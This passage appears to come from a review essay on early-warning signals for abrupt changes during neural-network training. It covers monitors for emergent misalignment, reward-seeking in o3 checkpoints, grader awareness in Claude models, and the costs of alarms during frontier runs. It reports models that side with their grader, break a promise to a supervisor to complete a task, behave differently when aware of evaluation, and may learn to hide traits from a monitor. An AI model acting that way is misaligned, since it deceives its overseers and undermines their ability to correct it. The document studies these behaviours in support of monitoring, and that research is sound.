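This is called critical slowing down. *TokaMind for Power Grid* (2026) applies it to electricity networks and lists ecosystems, the climate and epileptic seizures among the systems in which researchers have studied it.

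A first-order transition may give no such warning. The valley the network occupies can stay as steep as before while another valley becomes deeper. Recovery slows only if the network remains in the old valley until that valley flattens. Under the theory of Lavie and colleagues, growing fluctuations should therefore precede the first change in linear attention but need not precede copying in standard attention.

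The noise in training isn't steady either. Dong found that the strength of SGD's noise differed by a factor of 2.5 between networks stuck on a plateau and networks that had formed the circuit. A rise in variance could therefore come from a change in the noise, even when no transition is near.

### Losses that move together

Hennick and Corlouer (2026) proposed a related signal, the spectral heat capacity. They choose a set of test examples, record the loss on each over a sliding window of training steps, and compute the covariance matrix of these losses. The spectral heat capacity is the variance of the matrix's eigenvalues. It rises when many losses start to move together, as they might when the network begins to learn something the examples share.

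Suppose there are four examples, and the loss on each has a variance of 1:

| Correlation between any two losses | Eigenvalues | Spectral heat capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

The method doesn't require knowledge of the circuit and takes little more computation than running the examples through the network. Hennick and Corlouer tested it on deep linear networks, grokking, induction heads and emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after training on a narrow task), and the signal rose before the known transition. But the examples have to involve the ability being learned, and it is hard to choose them for an ability nobody expects. Losses could also move together while a network learns something gradually, so a rise in the signal doesn't prove that a jump is coming.

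Howe points out that they reported no lead times or false-alarm rates, and argues for reporting them based on a different spectral signal in Howe's grokking experiments. That signal at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms in a confirmation test and turned out to respond mostly to Howe's interventions.

### A ratio that crosses early

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, attaches a small clustering model to a network's activations to detect when they first contain usable groups. The centres of all the clusters start at the same point. β is the inverse of each cluster's variance, and its critical value is

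β_c = 1 / (largest variance of the activations in any direction)

When β exceeds β_c, the clusters are narrower than the data in at least one direction, and moving the centres apart improves the fit. If the data's largest variance along any direction is 4, β_c is 0.25. The ratio β/β_c is the warning signal, and it can be computed without labels.

In a transformer learning addition modulo 97, the ratio passed 1 at about step 37, and the network generalised at about step 8,900. The crossing gives little indication of when the network will generalise. With a tenth of the weight decay, generalisation took about 147,000 steps. In three runs without weight decay, the ratio passed 1 just as early, but none had generalised when training stopped at step 50,000. Those crossings may have been false alarms, or the runs may have been too short.

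To predict when the transition will happen, Yang adds a second formula, in which the delay is proportional to the weight decay to the power −1.23. The formula fits to within about 10 per cent at most of the six settings tested, but it comes from the same task, so a new task would need its own fit.

Yang also used the ratio to monitor an image network that learns without labels. After a harmful change to the training method, the ratio departed from its normal course at epoch 2 (an epoch is one pass through the data), eight epochs before the network's clustering accuracy did. A smaller batch size caused a similar early departure, but that network ended up better than normal. Yang ran each condition with only one seed, chose the thresholds after seeing the results, and did not measure how often they would raise false alarms.

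The largest language model in these experiments was the pretrained Pythia-160M. Yang trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations and tracked the ratio there. When Yang attached the clustering model directly to Pythia's activations, the ratio started above 1, so Yang could not observe a crossing.

### Detection during a run

After a training run ends, researchers can search all its checkpoints for changes, as Hoogland and colleagues did with the local learning coefficient. A monitor that checks each new checkpoint during training is more useful to a developer, but it may still give no warning before a transition.

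In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor for models that are trained further on data such as risky financial advice. They found seven directions in a model's activations for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every ten training steps, they measured how far the activations had moved along these directions to predict the share of misaligned answers. The monitor raised an alarm when the predicted share passed 6 per cent.

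Nghiem and colleagues tested the monitor on three datasets that they had not used for calibration. It missed 1.8 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0 per cent of the safe ones. These error rates measure detection rather than advance warning. In 20 of the 24 runs that became misaligned, the alarm came before or just as the misaligned behaviour passed the threshold. That count doesn't separate early alarms from simultaneous ones, so it doesn't show how much notice a developer would get. Even without advance notice, the monitor can be useful because reading activations takes less work than generating and grading answers. Nghiem and colleagues expect to have to recalibrate it when the model or training method changes.

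*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) studied a different setting, in which language models get stuck in repetitive loops while writing. Alarms based on a Mistral model's activations detected 99 per cent of these failures, but most fired after the loop had begun.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What must be known beforehand | Lead time | False alarms | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula of Aoyama and colleagues | batch size and context length | available before training | gives a date even for contexts too short for induction heads | models of up to 6.9 billion weights |
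| Combined alarm of Howe | the first half of the circuit and a test of the ability | median 1,900 steps | none in ten blocked runs of each language | two-layer transformers |
| Fixed ratio of Dong | the first half of the circuit and a ratio from similar models | about a fifth of the time to formation | untestable on these models, which all learned induction | public models of about 1 billion weights or fewer |
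| Spectral heat capacity of Hennick and Corlouer | examples that involve the ability | not reported | not reported | four kinds of known transition, including induction heads |
| β/β_c of Yang | a normal run for comparison, or the weight decay and a fitted delay | eight epochs in one image network | not measured | small networks, and an autoencoder on Pythia-160M |
| Trait monitor of Nghiem and colleagues | the relevant traits and labelled calibration runs | length not reported; alarm at or before the change in 20 of 24 runs | 2.0% of safe checkpoints | mainly models of 7 to 9 billion weights, with further tests at 14 billion |

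## Could these methods work while a frontier model is being trained?

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, costs so much to train that its developer normally makes only one full training run with a given set of settings. A ten-by-ten grid with three seeds per cell would take 300 runs, so nobody is likely to draw a phase diagram of frontier models the way Elhage and colleagues drew theirs. Some of the methods could still work for monitoring a single run.

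### What a frontier run rules out

A developer with only one training run can't look for two peaks across seeds, as Zhao, Qin and colleagues did, or vary the settings to find a boundary. Small proxy runs can fill in part of the phase diagram, but not for facts too rare for the proxy to learn. The developer can still take measurements at successive checkpoints, and could also copy a checkpoint and train the copies briefly with different data or learning rates. Ten copies, each trained for 1 per cent as long as the main run, would add 10 per cent to its cost and might reveal a nearby boundary.

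Developers also change the data mixture partway through training. This can alter the gradient noise, so growing fluctuations are no longer a reliable sign of a coming transition. The training loss can also drop just because the new text is easier to predict. Tests on fixed prompts avoid that problem, and a head's score for attending to the preceding token can be compared before and after the change. A forecast based on that score is less reliable, because the new data could speed up or delay the formation of the rest of the circuit after the score has triggered a warning.

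Nobody knows a precursor circuit for deception or most other behaviours that worry developers, so alarms like those of Howe and Dong, which monitor such circuits, can't be used for them. The local learning coefficient λ and the spectral heat capacity can be measured without a known circuit, although the heat capacity still requires examples that involve the ability being monitored.

After pretraining, frontier models go through a long phase of reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model generates its own training data, which change as it learns. The formula for induction heads, the mixing threshold for facts and the free energy of singular learning theory all assume a fixed source of data, so they don't carry over directly to RL. Reading activations on fixed prompts still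 works, because it doesn't require the training data to stay the same.

Outside researchers don't have a frontier model's intermediate checkpoints, so they can't use any method that reads weights or activations on that model. They can study open models such as Pythia and OLMo, or whatever training curves a developer publishes.

### The break in OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI published such a curve in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) released the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed loss as a shared measure for safety standards. The measure is log-perplexity, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, averaged over a text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

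The record covers 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluator METR, fits two straight lines to this record. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability of the right token so rose by about 2 per cent a year at first, and then by about 17 per cent a year.

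The kink in the graph is not evidence of a transition in what any model represents, although it looks like a continuous transition. Each point is a different model at the end of its pretraining, and the horizontal axis is the release date, which is not a setting of any network. Between two releases, OpenAI may have changed the model's size, data and architecture, and any of these changes could lower the loss without an abrupt change inside either model. Fitting two lines to a curve that bends smoothly will also produce a break.

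A forum comment, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation for the break, which is that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and much more computing power. Raschka would like to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would at least be closer to a control parameter. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions two possible problems with the measurement, a change in how the models split text into tokens and a small test set, but doubts that the break is an artefact.

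Loss can also stay flat while a model's abilities grow. The same article notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had similar losses, and attributes the progress between them almost entirely to training after pretraining. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a more recent mismatch in the opposite direction, in which the loss shows a break but two capability indexes do not. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use multiple output tokens.

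In December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on RL. A transition during RL therefore couldn't appear in either company's curve. To find a transition during pretraining, an analyst would need many checkpoints from the same run and a measure of what the model encodes.

### Did o3 change gradually?

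The best public evidence from inside a frontier RL run concerns reward-seeking, a model's tendency to do what it believes its grader rewards. A reward-seeker is hard to recognise because it behaves like a well-aligned model whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished reward-seeking from alignment by changing what models believed about the grader. They used four checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from an RL run that included no safety training.

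The researchers trained one copy of a checkpoint on invented documents in which, for example, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If both copies write code in the style their documents say the grader prefers, the model sides with the grader. Documents describing only the grader's preference would give an ambiguous result, because the model might infer that users want the same thing. Testing three features of coding style and six pairs of authorities, with two copies for each combination, took 36 trained copies per checkpoint.

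Later checkpoints sided more with the grader, on average over 14 coding evaluations. Results changed little for pairs that didn't include the grader, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, so the later checkpoints weren't simply more suggestible. The rise was pronounced and nearly steady in two of the four evaluations that the paper examines most closely, but smaller and less certain in the other two.

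Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty at an early and a late checkpoint. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. The last column gives the difference in log odds, which are less distorted near 0 and 100 per cent.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log odds |
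|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The effect became much larger, but two checkpoints can't show whether it grew steadily or jumped. Four checkpoints are only slightly better, since a sudden change could happen between any two consecutive ones. Averaging over 14 evaluations would also smooth out jumps that came at different times. At most, the coding results look more like a gradual trend than a single switch.

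The trend may also be specific to some kinds of RL. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the result on public checkpoints of Olmo 3 from before and after RL, and found no such effect. This doesn't refute the o3 result, because the two runs differ in so many ways, but it shows that RL doesn't always produce a measurable shift.

Little other work looks inside RL runs in this much detail. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) calls the finer dynamics of RL largely unexplored. It cites reports that basic capabilities accumulate in a first stage and reasoning emerges in a second. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Yuchen and colleagues found that the dominant part of the weight changes followed a straight line during training in 13 models. By extrapolating from early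 checkpoints, they cut training by up to a factor of 2.5 while keeping more than 96 per cent of the reasoning performance. This is encouraging for forecasting, but behaviour may not change smoothly even when the weights do. In the Boltzmann machines of Bachtis and colleagues, the output changed character when a smoothly growing weight passed 1.

### How selection spreads a trait

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes RL with the Price equation, which biologists use for natural selection. According to the equation's selection term, a trait becomes more common if attempts with it earn more reward than attempts without it, even if the trait doesn't cause the higher reward. In the paper's simplest experiment, the reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a trait that tended to accompany good actions also became more common.

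Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 per cent of a model's attempts include reasoning about the grader. These attempts earn an average reward of 0.7, and the others earn 0.5. If each round of training scales the probability of an attempt in proportion to its reward, the odds of grader reasoning grow by a factor of 1.4 per round:

| Round | Odds | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 20% |
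| 5 | 1.34 | 57% |
| 10 | 7.2 | 88% |
| 15 | 39 | 97% |

The trait's share follows an S-shaped curve even though its advantage stays constant, so a steep rise during RL is weak evidence of a transition.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduce a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They aim to find which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address those pressures.

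### A phase diagram for reward-seeking

The essay *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to propose that reward-seeking becomes more likely as RL includes more environments, each of which is a kind of task together with its grader. The transformers in the experiments on data diversity also moved towards a general rule as the number of training tasks grew. The researchers wanted the general rule in those experiments, but in RL the general rule may be to work out what the grader checks.

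In the toy model, each attempt uses either reward-seeking or a skill specific to its environment. Both approaches can eventually earn full reward, and each improves faster the more often the model uses it. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts out more effective and the specific skill doesn't catch up too soon. It can also win from an equal start if the model gets better at it quickly enough.

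A model that reasons about the grader in one training environment becomes more likely to do so in similar ones, and its skill at using that reasoning transfers too. If this reward-seeking transfers at least as well as the skills specific to each environment, and is more effective on average, adding environments favours it. The control parameters are the number of environments and the initial probability of reward-seeking, and the order parameter is the final share of reward-seeking. Reward-seeking dominates above a critical number of environments.

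The boundary is nearly a straight line on log-log axes, so it approximately follows a power law. For example, if making reward-seeking ten times rarer at the start tripled the critical number of environments, making it a hundred times rarer would multiply that number by nine. A developer could therefore shift the outcome before RL begins by making reward-seeking rarer. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also studies how the starting model affects RL and describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

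The toy model assumes that getting better at one approach doesn't help with the other, which its author considers unrealistic. The author also thinks testing the model on existing RL runs would be hopelessly difficult, because nobody could isolate any one assumption, and suggests using small language models with deliberately chosen skill gaps instead. Until someone runs those experiments, developers can't use the diagram to work out how many environments are too many.

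### Order parameters for emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning is a better place to look for abrupt changes because runs are short and inexpensive enough for researchers to save many checkpoints. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on narrow sets of harmful advice until they misbehaved broadly. In the simplest case, they trained only a small add-on that writes a single direction into the model's activations. That direction rotated abruptly during training, which makes it an order parameter for the representation itself, and they linked the rotation to a transition in behaviour.

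Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, measured the outputs instead. They wrote order parameters as plain-English questions, such as how aligned or wordy an answer is, and had a language model score the answers. They calculated how much of the total change in the outputs each question captured. The behaviour changed after the size of the gradient peaked. That delay could give a developer some warning, but the peak doesn't show which behaviour is about to change.

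The first internal change may not be specific either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studied how a student model picks up a trait, such as a favourite colour, from a teacher model. Broad shifts common to many teachers came before more specific patterns. In one case, the teacher preferred vermilion, but the student ended up with larger gains for red and scarlet than for vermilion. A monitor might therefore detect a change early but misidentify the trait.

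### Has any laboratory tracked features through a large run?

Anthropic has come closest in public to using these methods while training a frontier model. According to Højmark and colleagues' summary of the company's reports, researchers used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, on Claude Fable 5. The model represented environments that were easy to cheat in differently from those that were hard to cheat in. This difference grew over training, as did the model's unspoken reasoning about graders. When the researchers pushed the activations away from the grader representation, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled RL episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

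A developer can follow a chosen feature through frontier RL and test whether it affects behaviour. But a feature's growth over training isn't evidence of an abrupt change, and the researchers had to decide in advance which feature to look for.

### Is such monitoring worth the cost?

The main argument for using these methods during training is that behavioural tests are becoming less reliable. OpenAI notes that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of such tests. An internal measurement could show that a model is tracking its grader even when its answers look fine. It would be useful even without a sharp phase boundary, since a developer also needs to know if reward-seeking is increasing gradually. Probes on fixed prompts also add little compute to a large run.

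The strongest objections are to automatic alarms. None of the forecasts has passed a test on a frontier run, and more checks produce more false alarms. A developer who tracked 100 features at 500 checkpoints, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per check, should expect about 50 false alarms. Pausing the run each time would be expensive, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. Training a model to avoid triggering a monitor is also risky, because the model may learn to encode the same thing in a way that the monitor misses.

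Routine recording seems like a better first step than alarms that stop training. A developer could run the same prompts at every checkpoint, store the activations and losses, and save extra checkpoints around changes in data or learning rate. Researchers could then use those records to measure how early warnings come on real runs and how often they are false. They would need those measurements to justify a threshold for stopping training.

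Outside researchers would need closely spaced checkpoints, access to activations, and a log of every change in settings, not just permission to query the finished model. For RL they would also need the environments and graders. Højmark and colleagues had to train copies of intermediate o3 checkpoints, which they could do because the study was a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI. Apollo Research has since announced a pilot with OpenAI as a step towards embedded evaluations.

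Giving outsiders access doesn't guarantee that anyone else can check their findings. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. Detailed records of how a model learns could raise the same concern, so a monitoring agreement would have to settle beforehand which measurements the outsiders may publish.
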